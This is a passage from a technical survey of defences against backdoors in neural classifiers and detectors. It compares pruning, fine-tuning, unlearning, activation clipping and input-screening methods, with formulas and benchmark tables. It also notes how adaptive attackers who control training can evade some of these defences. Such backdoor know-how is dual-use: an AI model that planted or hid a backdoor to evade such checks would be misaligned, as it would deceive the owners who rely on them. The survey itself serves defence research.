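The method assumes that the backdoor and the ordinary task use different units. An attacker who controls training can make them share units, and pruning alone then ruins the model before removing the backdoor. Fine-tuning helps then because clean images activate the shared units. Against such an attacker, Fine-Pruning cut the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and spoken digits, but only to 36.6% for traffic signs.

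### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for units that are sensitive to small changes in their weights and biases, rather than units that are inactive. They multiply each unit's incoming weights by 1 + *δ* and its bias by 1 + *ξ*, choosing small values of *δ* and *ξ* that increase the model's errors on clean images as much as possible. In the backdoored models they tested, most of the resulting errors went to the target class, even though no image contained the trigger. A slight increase in a backdoor unit's weights or bias can be enough to activate it.

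Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each unit a mask *m* between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Write *L*(*a*, *b*) for the average loss on clean images when *a* multiplies the units' weights and *b* their biases. ANP solves

min over *m* of { *α*·*L*(*m*, 1) + (1 − *α*)·max over *δ*, *ξ* of *L*(*m* + *δ*, 1 + *ξ*) }

where every *δ* and *ξ* lies between −*ε* and *ε*. The term with *α* keeps the pruned model accurate, and the other keeps it accurate under the worst small disturbance. The method alternates between a step that makes the disturbance worse and a step that adjusts the masks. At the end, it switches off every unit whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights alone.

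ANP needs little data because it learns only 4,810 masks for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

The settings can matter a great deal, however. Wu and Wang varied the limit *ε* and the number of steps used to find each disturbance, and measured the success rate of a blended trigger after repair:

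| Limit *ε* | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.19% | 13.40% | 1.06% | 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 0.46% | 1.30% | 5.30% | 31.34% |

A small limit and one step make the disturbance too weak to expose the backdoor units. With a large limit and many steps, so many healthy units look sensitive that the backdoor units no longer stand out. Clean accuracy was between 92.7% and 94.3% in all eight cases, and an owner who chose the most accurate one would have left the attack working 31% of the time.

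Wu and Wang suggest choosing settings on a known attack, and found that the same settings tend to suit different attacks. An owner could plant a simple backdoor in a copy of the model, find settings that remove it, and use them on the original. The settings may need to change with the network, though. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, *ε* = 0.4 was too large and Wu and Wang had to halve it.

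### Pruning without any data

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses only the network's weights to choose which channels to prune. Channels are the units of a convolutional network, and each applies one set of filters across the whole image. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. A trigger is a small change to the image with a large effect, so the channels that respond to it should have large Lipschitz constants.

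The exact constant is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. For channel *k* in layer *l*,

Lipschitz constant ≤ *σ*(*W*ₖ) · *σ*(*W*⁽¹⁾) · … · *σ*(*W*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where *W*ₖ holds the channel's own weights, the other matrices hold those of the earlier layers, and *σ* is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the owner only has to compare *σ*(*W*ₖ). The method prunes a channel if

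*σ*(*W*ₖ) > mean + *u* · standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the layer. If they are 1.0 and 0.2 and *u* is 3, every channel above 1.6 goes.

On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. It took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The owner still has to choose *u*. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, and found that values between 3 and 4 work for most networks, although the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. Lowering *u* usually disables the backdoor before it reduces clean accuracy, so an owner with some clean images can lower *u* until accuracy starts to drop and then raise it slightly. The gap between the value that disables the backdoor and the value that reduces accuracy was narrowest for a clean-label attack, so this rule is least safe against that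 attack.

### Why fine-tuning can leave the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning a model on clean images without the trigger can leave a backdoor largely effective. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a blended backdoor for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

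The model already classifies clean images well, so it has little left to learn from them. For the usual training loss, the gradient for the logit of class *k* is

*p*ₖ − 1 if *k* is the correct class, and *p*ₖ otherwise

where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k*. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient for its logit is −0.001, and the weights hardly move. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the gradients in the last convolutional layer were very small. They were also no larger for units involved in the backdoor than for the rest.

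A higher learning rate moves the weights further, but it also damages the ordinary features. In Wu and Wang's tests with 500 images, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 reduced the average attack success rate to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Doubling the rate reduced attack success to 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

FT-SAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, disturbs the weights before each training step so that the model has something to learn again. Units involved in the backdoor often have unusually large weights, so the method disturbs large weights the most. It solves

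min over *w* of max over *e* of *L*(*w* + *e*), where √( Σ (*e*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ)² ) ≤ *ρ*

Here *w* holds the model's weights, *e* the disturbance, and *L* is the loss on clean images. The limit *ρ* applies to changes relative to the size of each weight. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient for weight *i*, the most damaging disturbance is approximately

*e*ᵢ = *ρ* · *w*ᵢ² · *g*ᵢ / √( Σ (*w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ)² )

If two weights, 2 and 0.5, both have a gradient of 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.1, the square root is 0.206 and the disturbances are 0.194 and 0.012. The larger weight is four times the smaller one, but its disturbance is 16 times as large.

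The method then computes the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. In the experiment with the blended trigger, these gradients were larger for units involved in the backdoor, and the attack success rate fell to 4.9%. Each update needs two gradient calculations, so training takes roughly twice as long as plain fine-tuning. The owner has to choose *ρ* as well as the learning rate.

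### A fine-tuned copy as the teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) repairs a backdoored model using a fine-tuned copy of it as a teacher. The owner fine-tunes the copy on the clean set and freezes it. The backdoored model, the student, then trains on the same images to match both the correct labels and the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds. At each position, it adds up the squares of the activations of all the layer's channels. If *A*_T and *A*_S are the maps of the teacher and the student, the student minimises

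classification loss + *β* · Σ over layers of ‖ *A*_T/‖*A*_T‖ − *A*_S/‖*A*_S‖ ‖

Dividing each map by its length means that the penalty depends on where a layer responds and not on how strongly.

With 5% of the training data, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99% to 7.2%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 37.4%. Both lowered accuracy by slightly less than three points. The student network's advantage over plain fine-tuning is a little surprising, because its teacher was also produced by fine-tuning and may still contain part of the backdoor. Li and colleagues explain that matching the teacher's attention maps brings units that respond to the trigger into line with units that carry ordinary features.

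These results depended on choosing a different *β* for each attack, which an owner who doesn't know the attack can't do. NAD has also done worse in some later studies. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that NAD still left a noticeable attack success rate and lowered accuracy. Their version also makes the student match the relations between the attention maps of different layers. Its attack success rate was up to 94.85% lower than NAD's.

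### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

If a detector has reconstructed a trigger, the owner can use it to reverse what the attacker taught the model. The owner adds the reconstructed trigger to some of the clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on both kinds of image. With *T̂*(*x*) for an image carrying the reconstructed trigger, the model minimises

average over clean images of [ −log *p*_y(*x*) − log *p*_y(*T̂*(*x*)) ]

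where *p*_y is the probability of the correct class. Unlike fine-tuning on clean images alone, this produces large gradients for the units that serve the backdoor, because the altered images activate them and the model gets those images wrong.

The quality of the reconstructed trigger limits how well the repair can work. Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with its own repair step on ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models. It reduced the success rate of a clean-label attack from 99.9% to 4.6%. On four models, including one with a warping trigger, the success rate did not change at all, probably because Neural Cleanse found no suspicious class and so made no repair. In another model, with a patch trigger, the backdoor disappeared but clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 57.2%.

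### I-BAU and SAU

I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues published in 2021, does not need a reconstructed trigger or a target class. It searches for a harmful change during the repair itself:

1. With the model fixed, find one small change *v* that does the most damage when added to all the clean images.
2. With *v* fixed, train the model to classify the altered images correctly.
3. Repeat, since the repaired model may have a different weakness.

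As a formula, with *θ* for the model's weights,

min over *θ* of max over ‖*v*‖ ≤ *ε* of the average of *L*( *f*_θ(*x* + *v*), *y* )

The same *v* has to work on many images, so the search tends to find changes that act like a trigger. The owner chooses the size limit *ε*. If it is too small, the search may not find anything like the real trigger. If it is too large, the model has to learn from badly distorted images.

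Simply alternating between the two steps overlooks the fact that the most harmful *v* changes when the model does. The full gradient is

d*L*/d*θ* = ∂*L*/∂*θ* + (d*v*/d*θ*)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*v*

If the search always found an exact peak inside the size limit, ∂*L*/∂*v* and the extra term would both be zero. A search of a few steps does not reach the peak, so I-BAU estimates the extra term and includes it. The "I" in the method's name refers to this "implicit hypergradient".

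Wei, Zhang and colleagues refined the idea in 2023 with Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU). Many image changes that fool a model exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, so training against all of them wastes effort. SAU keeps a frozen copy of the original model and, for each image, looks for a change that makes both the copy and the model under repair give the same wrong answer. It then trains the model under repair to answer correctly, or at least differently from the copy.

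A surviving backdoor would produce such shared errors, because the original and repaired models would both assign the triggered image to the target class. If the trigger is within SAU's size limit and no shared errors remain within that limit, the backdoor is gone. But the owner doesn't know how large the trigger is, and the search can miss some shared errors.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines unlearning, fine-tuning and pruning. To find the backdoor's target class, they first train a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until it does little better than guessing. This suppresses the ordinary features but leaves the backdoor mostly intact, so the class to which the copy now gives the highest average log-probability is the likely target. In their tests, this always identified the right class.

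The repair then pushes all other images away from that class *c*. If *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, the penalty for a clean image that does not belong to *c* is

max( 0, *z*_c − max over *k* ≠ *c* of *z*ₖ + 3 )

Suppose the suspect class is "speed limit" and a stop sign has logits of 9 for "stop" and 7 for "speed limit". The gap is 2, so the penalty is 1, and training continues until the gap reaches 3. A trigger then has to shift the gap by more than 3 to change the answer. At this stage, the ordinary classification loss excludes images of class *c*, and accuracy on that class drops to about chance.

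Finally, the method finds the features whose last-layer weights for class *c* changed most during the repair. It prunes those features and fine-tunes the rest of the model to restore accuracy on class *c*. Pruning first makes it harder for the backdoor to return during fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the margin matters by training gently enough that ordinary fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 92.7%. Requiring a margin of 1 lowered the rate to 69.6%, and a margin of 10 lowered it to 4.8%. Adding a smaller penalty for images whose own class scores only slightly above the others reduced it to 0.7%.

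The method also works on backdoors that appear only after compression. The researchers repaired the full-precision models, then quantised or pruned them and measured the attack.

| Backdoor | No repair | Rounding defence | Logit-Margin Repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary attacks, average | 96.8% | 89.4% | 0.5% |
| Appears after 8-bit quantisation | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Appears after 8-bit quantisation, second version | 99.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
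| Appears after pruning | 100.0% | 99.4% | 1.5% |

As expected, the rounding defence from *Nearest is Not Dearest* does little against backdoors that don't depend on rounding. An owner who plans to quantise the model would therefore need two defences, unless a single one worked against both kinds of backdoor.

Logit-Margin Repulsion always selects exactly one suspect class, even if the model has no backdoor or every class is a target. It therefore suits all-to-one attacks best, and an owner should compare the selected class with a detector's results before starting removal.

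### How the methods compare

The next table shows average results on CIFAR-10 from two studies. Zhu and colleagues used 2,500 clean images and ten attacks. Yang and colleagues used 100 clean images and the nine ordinary attacks. A dash means the study did not include the method.

| Method | Clean accuracy, 2023 study | Attack success, 2023 study | Clean accuracy, 2026 study | Attack success, 2026 study |
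|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.2% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.8% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.1% | 21.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% |
| ANP | 90.8% | 30.1% | – | – |
| NAD | 91.5% | 23.7% | 89.8% | 23.2% |
| Trigger unlearning | 87.9% | 63.4% | – | – |
| I-BAU | 88.2% | 5.7% | 90.2% | 15.9% |
| FT-SAM | 92.1% | 2.5% | – | – |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | – | – | 95.0% | 0.5% |

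Accuracy rises after some repairs in the 2023 study because two of the backdoored models started at only about 84.5%, and further training improved them.

In both studies, the best method was developed by the people who ran the tests, which is a reason to discount the results. ANP left an average attack success rate of 1.2% in its original study, but 18% in tests by Zheng and colleagues and 30% in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Fine-Pruning left between 21% and 67% in later comparisons. The highest figure comes from Li and colleagues, who suspect that their network had too few units in its last convolutional layer to separate the backdoor from ordinary features. FT-SAM and Logit-Margin Repulsion may also perform worse once others have tested them as often.

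Results also varied widely between attacks, so an owner who knows only the average has little idea what happened to the backdoor in a particular model. In the 2023 study, ANP reduced a patch backdoor to 3.8% but left one triggered by faint stripes at 97.2%. Fine-Pruning left one attack at 67.7% and another at 0.7%.

The amount of data is another limit. Most of these studies used 500 to 2,500 images, far more than the 150 that the owner with 50 images per class set aside for changing the model. The 2026 results with 100 images are the closest match. In a further test of Logit-Margin Repulsion, ten images were enough to reduce the success rate of common attacks to about 0.5%, although more images gave better accuracy.

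### Malware classifiers

A malware classifier has only two classes, "malware" and "benign", which is too few for detectors that compare classes. The attacker wants malicious programs with the trigger to pass as benign. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair for these models that does not depend on comparing classes.

They noticed that a healthy model has similar activations for malware with and without the trigger, while a backdoored model has very different ones. PBP first trains a new network from random weights to classify the clean examples and to imitate the backdoored model's activations. The units that matter most for this imitation are the suspects. PBP then fine-tunes the backdoored model with the update

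*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · *m* · ∇*L*

where *η* is the learning rate and *m* is −1 for the suspect units and 1 for all others. Ordinary units learn from the clean examples as usual. The suspects move in the opposite direction, which takes their activations away from those of the backdoored model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on classifiers for Windows programs and Android apps. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, PBP cut the attack success rate from about 100% to almost zero. Other fine-tuning methods were unstable and often left the rate above 90%. PBP also worked when the clean data had only one malware sample for every 25 benign ones, which is useful because benign programs are easier to collect. In image classification, it beat an earlier method against four attacks on CIFAR-10, but most of the evidence comes from malware.

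### Object detectors

A backdoor in an object detector may make it misclassify an object that carries the trigger or miss the object. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind I-BAU for an owner who doesn't know which failure to expect.

Their method picks one object in each picture and searches for a harmful change inside its box. Let *τ* be the score a class needs before the detector reports an object. The search tries to minimise either

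softplus(*τ* − highest wrong score), to make the detector misname the object, or

softplus(highest score − *τ*), to make the object disappear

where softplus(*t*) = log(1 + e^*t*), a smooth version of max(0, *t*). It gives more weight to whichever goal is closer to success, on the assumption that a backdoor makes its own kind of error easier to produce. The detector then trains on the altered picture with an extra penalty,

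softplus(*τ* − correct score) + softplus(highest wrong score − *τ*)

which applies only to predictions about the chosen object. Without this restriction, the many predictions about the background and other objects would drown out the correction.

The tests covered three detectors and used either 500 clean pictures of everyday scenes or 100 of traffic signs. The table gives the median results. Among objects with the trigger, correct detection is the share that the detector finds and names correctly.

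| Pictures | Repair | Attack success | Correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | Best older method | 94.5% | 15.6% |
| Everyday scenes | New method | 16.3% | 67.6% |
| Traffic signs | Best older method | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| Traffic signs | New method | 3.7% | 86.1% |

The older methods included Fine-Pruning and FT-SAM, so FT-SAM's success on CIFAR-10 did not carry over. Most pruning methods also assume convolutional channels, so they do not transfer easily to detectors built on transformers.

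With a quarter of the clean data, the attack success rate after the new repair rose to 26.9% for everyday scenes and 10.8% for signs. Attacks that make objects disappear were harder to remove than attacks that change their labels. In everyday scenes, the disappearance attacks still worked 37.9% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the label-changing attacks. This is a serious gap because a driverless car that misses a pedestrian is as dangerous as one that mistakes the pedestrian for something else.

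### What TrojAI's repair round found

TrojAI scored repairs with a single number called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A perfect repair scores 1. The score is convenient for ranking repairs, but an owner would want to see backdoor removal and retained accuracy separately. A repair that removes half of the backdoor and keeps all the accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that removes the whole backdoor and halves the accuracy.

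In a June 2024 round on street-sign classifiers, simple weight pruning left the backdoored models with an attack success rate of 24% and reduced their clean accuracy to 71%. Its fidelity was 0.52. A method from the research company SRI corrects the model's activations as each image arrives. It lowered the attack success rate to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96%. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. SRI trained the correction on 288 similar sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, a collection that an ordinary owner does not have.

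Other methods change the weights themselves. SEAM first retrains the model on clean images with random labels, to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its ordinary task. It then retrains the model with the correct labels, which restores only that ability. Backdoors disturb the symmetry that a well-trained network normally develops, so ETF-FT replaces the last layer with fixed, evenly spaced weights and fine-tunes everything before it.

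Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. Repair lowers the risk but may leave weaknesses that the owner can't see.

### Choosing a method

An owner should repair copies of the model and keep the original, since a failed repair is hard to undo. Channel-Lipschitz pruning takes little compute, so it suits a first attempt on a convolutional network. For an owner with a few hundred clean images, FT-SAM and Logit-Margin Repulsion have the best published results, though FT-SAM's come from a larger clean set. Trigger unlearning makes sense when a detector has produced a trigger that also works on new images. Methods that train on the clean set need it to be free of poisoned images, and I-BAU is especially sensitive to them.

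| Method | Clean data in tests | Computing | What the owner must know or choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1–5% of the training set | Seconds to minutes on a graphics card | Learning rate |
| Fine-Pruning | 1–5% | Seconds to about 25 minutes | Acceptable loss of accuracy |
| ANP | 1–5% | Seconds to minutes | Size of the disturbance and number of steps |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | None, or a few images to choose *u* | Seconds, without a graphics card | Threshold *u*; needs a convolutional network |
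| FT-SAM | 5% | About twice plain fine-tuning | Size of the disturbance |
| NAD | 1–5% | Two rounds of fine-tuning | Weight *β* |
| Trigger unlearning | 5% | A trigger search for every class, then fine-tuning | Target class and a working reconstructed trigger |
| I-BAU | 100–2,500 images | Fine-tuning with repeated searches | Size limit for the harmful change |
| SAU | A small clean set | Like I-BAU, but with two models in memory | Size limit for the harmful changes |
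| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 10–2,500 images | A short unlearning run, then fine-tuning | Required margin; assumes one target class |
| PBP | 1% | Training a second network, then fine-tuning | Nothing about the attack |
| Object-detector repair | 1.25–5% | Several search steps for each picture, then fine-tuning | Weight of the extra penalty; assumes the trigger is on an object |

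## Limiting activations and screening inputs while the model runs

An owner can also leave the weights alone and protect the model while it runs. Some must, because a regulator or customer has approved one exact version of the model and new weights would need a new approval. Others have too few clean images for fine-tuning, or suspect a backdoor but can't prove it and don't want to alter a model that may not have one. Switching off a run-time defence restores the original model exactly. But the defence changes some of the model's answers while it is on, so an approval based on tested behaviour may not cover it.

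### A ceiling on each unit

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so their activations have no upper limit. Li and colleagues note that this helps a trigger produce very large signals inside the network. Wang and colleagues, whose MM-BD method relies on the same kind of overfitting, add a limit. If a unit's activation is *a* and its limit is *z*, the next layer receives min(*a*, *z*).

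In the Fine-Pruning example, units A and B have weights of −1 and 1, and a positive total means "speed limit". A clean stop sign gives activations of 4 and 1, and a clean speed limit sign gives 1 and 3. If a trigger on the stop sign raises B to 9, the total is −4 + 9 = 5 and the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. Limiting B to 3 lowers the total to −4 + 3 = −1, so the model classifies it as a stop sign. The clean signs keep their totals of −3 and 2. Pruning B would also have stopped this trigger, but the clean speed limit sign's total would have fallen to −1 and the model would have classified it as a stop sign.

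The limits should be as low as possible without disturbing clean images. Write *g*_c(*x*) for the original logit of class *c*, *ḡ*_c(*x*) for the logit after clipping, and *z*_l for the list of limits in layer *l*. The method minimises

average over clean images and classes of [ *ḡ*_c(*x*) − *g*_c(*x*) ]² + *λ* · Σ over layers of ‖*z*_l‖

The first term keeps the logits close to their original values, and the second pushes the limits down. The method adjusts *λ* as it goes so that the clipped model still classifies at least 95% of the clean set correctly. All the units in a convolutional channel share one limit, so the method has few numbers to learn.

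With 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rates of patch, blended and one-pixel attacks from above 90% to between 1.8% and 12.2%. Clean accuracy fell from about 91% to between 87% and 91%. The chessboard trigger still worked more than 99% of the time, and even 500 images per class only reduced that to about 54%. This trigger raises activations only slightly above their usual range, so a limit that spares clean images has little effect on it. In the example above, a trigger that lowered A to 2 and raised B to 3 would give a total of 1 without reaching the limit.

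*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* points out that the MM-BD paper does not report how often clipping restores the correct class. After clipping, the model may no longer classify a triggered stop sign as "speed limit" but could still misclassify it as "warning". A follow-up paper by the same group reports how often the correct class is restored.

### Comparing the clipped model with the original

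The follow-up, *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), makes two changes. One is that its method, MMAC, penalises MM-BD's statistic, the maximum margin, instead of the size of the limits. The margin is computed on the clipped model and averaged over the classes. This targets the inflated margin directly, but MMAC has to repeat the search for the maximum margins as the limits change. Setting it up took 274 seconds per model, compared with 25 for the older version.

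The other change is to keep both networks running, a method they call MMDF. For each input, the owner takes the class that the original network picks and computes

*S* = margin of that class in the original network − its margin in the clipped network

In the two-unit example, the triggered stop sign has *S* = 5 − (−1) = 6, and both clean signs have *S* = 0. The owner fits a normal curve to the values of *S* on the clean set and flags any input whose *S* falls in the top 0.5% of that curve. The system uses the original network's answer for unflagged inputs. For a flagged input, it either gives no answer or uses the clipped network's highest-scoring class, excluding the original network's answer.

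The table shows average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class. The last row gives the accuracy of healthy models.

| Trigger | No defence | Older clipping | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| Patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Different for each image | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
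| Clean-label patch | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Healthy models, clean accuracy | 91.4% | 88.7% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

MMAC clearly beats the older clipping only on the chessboard and warping triggers. Its chessboard results had a standard deviation of 36 points across models, and the chessboard trigger still worked 58% of the time when it had a single source class. Most of the improvement comes from running the two networks side by side.

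MMDF's rates look so low partly because a flagged input can never receive the class the original network chose. The share of triggered images that receive their true class is a harder test, and it was between 81% and 87% for five of the triggers and 67% for the chessboard.

MMDF changes a healthy model's answer only when it flags the input, so the 2.4-point accuracy loss in the last row means that it falsely flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times the intended 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that the curve is hard to estimate well from a small clean set. On the German signs, with five images per class, healthy models lost about 4.5 points.

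An attacker who controlled training and knew the defence raised the attack success rate against MMAC to 53%, but the model's accuracy on clean inputs fell to 78%, low enough that most buyers would reject it. With MMDF, the same attack succeeded 2.3% of the time.

### STRIP and its entropy test

Unlike clipping, which needs access to the inside of the network, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) needs only the probabilities that the model returns. Even someone using an app that sends pictures to a remote server could apply it, if the server reports those probabilities. STRIP blends each incoming image with several clean images and checks how the model classifies the mixtures. A picture of a stop sign mixed with other signs should produce uncertain predictions. If the stop sign carries a strong trigger, the trigger usually survives the mixing and the model still gives the target class a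 high probability.

For *N* mixtures, where *p*_i is the probability of class *i*, the score is

*H* = (1/*N*) · Σ over mixtures of [ −Σ over classes of *p*_i log₂ *p*_i ]

Suppose a model with three classes sees two mixtures of each image:

| Image | Probabilities, mixture 1 | Entropy | Probabilities, mixture 2 | Entropy | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
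| Stop sign with trigger | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01, 0.99, 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The entropy formula measures how confident the model is about each mixture, although Gao and colleagues describe low entropy as a sign that the answer stays the same from one mixture to the next. If the model classified one mixture as "stop" and the other as "warning", both with complete confidence, *H* would be zero even though the answer had changed. A model that is overconfident on blended pictures may therefore cause false alarms.

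The owner sets the threshold from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, *H* averaged 0.97 for clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.30. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27.

At that false-alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggered photographs or images of German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, although the rate is below 1% in every case according to the paper's text. It also detected triggered inputs to a model with ten triggers, each aimed at a different class. Screening with ten mixtures per image added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

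Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has a weakness against triggers that work only on certain source classes. Mixing in a picture from another class weakens the source-class features, so the trigger may stop working, just as a clean image would no longer be assigned to its own class.

### Input screening in newer tests

STRIP has done much worse in recent comparisons. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it against nine attacks and measured the AUC for telling triggered images from clean ones. STRIP averaged 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the German signs. Against warping triggers it scored 0.46 on both datasets, slightly worse than guessing, and even against an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.64.

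Their own detector, TED++, compares an image's activations at every layer with those of clean images from the class the model predicts. A triggered image tends to resemble its true class in the early layers and drift towards the target class in later ones. With five clean images per class, TED++ averaged 0.97 and 0.96. The method in *IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies some of the network's parameters and checks whether the model stays confident. In tests by Le and colleagues, it averaged 0.89 and 0.84 but had trouble with source-specific triggers.

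STRIP still works where its assumption holds. In *STEP* (2026), a study of speaker recognition, it achieved an AUC of at least 0.9997 when detecting two trigger sounds added to the recording. SCALE-UP, which brightens an image and flags it if the predicted class stays the same, performed at chance on the same audio. On vision transformers, *DetectViT* (2026) reports that SCALE-UP wrongly flagged between 31% and 65% of clean images. *RPP* (2026) shows that STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all weaken sharply as some classes become much rarer than others in the training data.

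### FIRE

A detector flags suspicious inputs but doesn't supply their correct class. A door with a face scanner can stay shut until a guard comes, but a car approaching a sign has to identify it right away. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second case with a method that takes inputs flagged by a separate detector and tries to recover their true class.

Like CEPA, FIRE assumes that a trigger shifts a layer's activations in roughly the same direction for every image. An owner who knew the trigger could find this direction by adding the trigger to some clean images and averaging the shift. When the trigger is unknown, FIRE estimates the direction *b* from three averages: *μ*_clean over the clean set, *μ*_flagged over the inputs flagged so far, and *μ*_altered over blurred and recoloured copies of those inputs. The copies help because blurring and recolouring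 tend to damage a trigger more than they damage ordinary features.

*b* = ½ (*μ*_flagged − *μ*_clean) + ½ (*μ*_flagged − *μ*_altered)

corrected activations = *h*(*x*) − *b*

Suppose a layer has two units and its average activations are (2, 1) for clean images, (2, 6) for flagged ones and (2, 2) for the altered copies. Then *b* = (0, 4.5), and subtracting it changes a flagged image's activations from (3, 6) to (3, 1.5). The rest of the network classifies the image from these corrected values.

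The right layer to correct depends on the attack. In a CIFAR-10 model, correcting the first layer restored 91% of images with a patch but under 3% of those with a trigger that differs for each image. The second kind of attack required correcting the last layer tested. FIRE therefore tries the layers in order and accepts the first correction that changes the model's answer.

When Ahlers and colleagues gave the method the real trigger and picked the best layer, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 models. Once deployed, the method has to learn the direction from the attack itself. The table shows the share of triggered images classified correctly, averaged over seven attacks per dataset. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads its edges, and ZIP rebuilds the image with an image generator.

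| Method | CIFAR-10 | German signs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.8% | 8.4% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 58.7% | 40.7% | 3 ms |
| ZIP | 38.7% | 40.6% | 1.4–1.5 s |
| FIRE, first flagged image | 21.8% | 55.6% | 12–17 ms |
| FIRE, tenth flagged image | 72.8% | 65.9% | 12–17 ms |

The correction starts poorly because, after one flagged image, *μ*_flagged equals *h*(*x*), and the corrected activations come to ½ (*μ*_clean + *μ*_altered). Half of the corrected signal then comes from an average clean image that has nothing to do with the sign in front of the car. More flagged images usually help, though on the German signs, results for three of the seven attacks were slightly or clearly worse at the tenth image than at the first.

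An owner can shorten this learning period by using ShrinkPad to make the altered copies. When Ahlers and colleagues tried this, accuracy matched ShrinkPad's on the first image and improved with further images for six of seven attacks. If a detector has reconstructed a working trigger, the owner can also add it to clean images and compute the direction before any attack.

The tests of FIRE used 100 clean images, but about ten in total were enough for most attacks. The times were measured on a data-centre graphics card, so FIRE would probably take longer in a car or on a phone.

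### When most flagged inputs are clean

FIRE treats every flagged input as triggered. When 10% of the flagged images were clean, average accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell by 1.2 points. When 20% were clean, it fell by 4.3 points on average, though accuracy fell by 12.4 points for the warping attack and rose for the blended attack. Ahlers and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates realistic detector errors.

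That seems too optimistic, because triggered inputs are rare in normal service. Suppose one image in 1,000 carries a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 triggered ones and 999 clean ones, so 91% of the flagged images are clean. To lower that share to 20%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 4,200. None of the detectors above has been shown to have such a low false-alarm rate.

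FIRE can also misclassify clean images that a detector flags by mistake. It accepts the first correction that changes the classifier's answer, so a correct answer becomes wrong if the correction at any layer changes it. The tests with imperfect detectors measured accuracy only on triggered images, so how often this happens is unknown. An owner could reduce these errors by using FIRE only when two different detectors flag the same input.

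### Running costs and one-time repair

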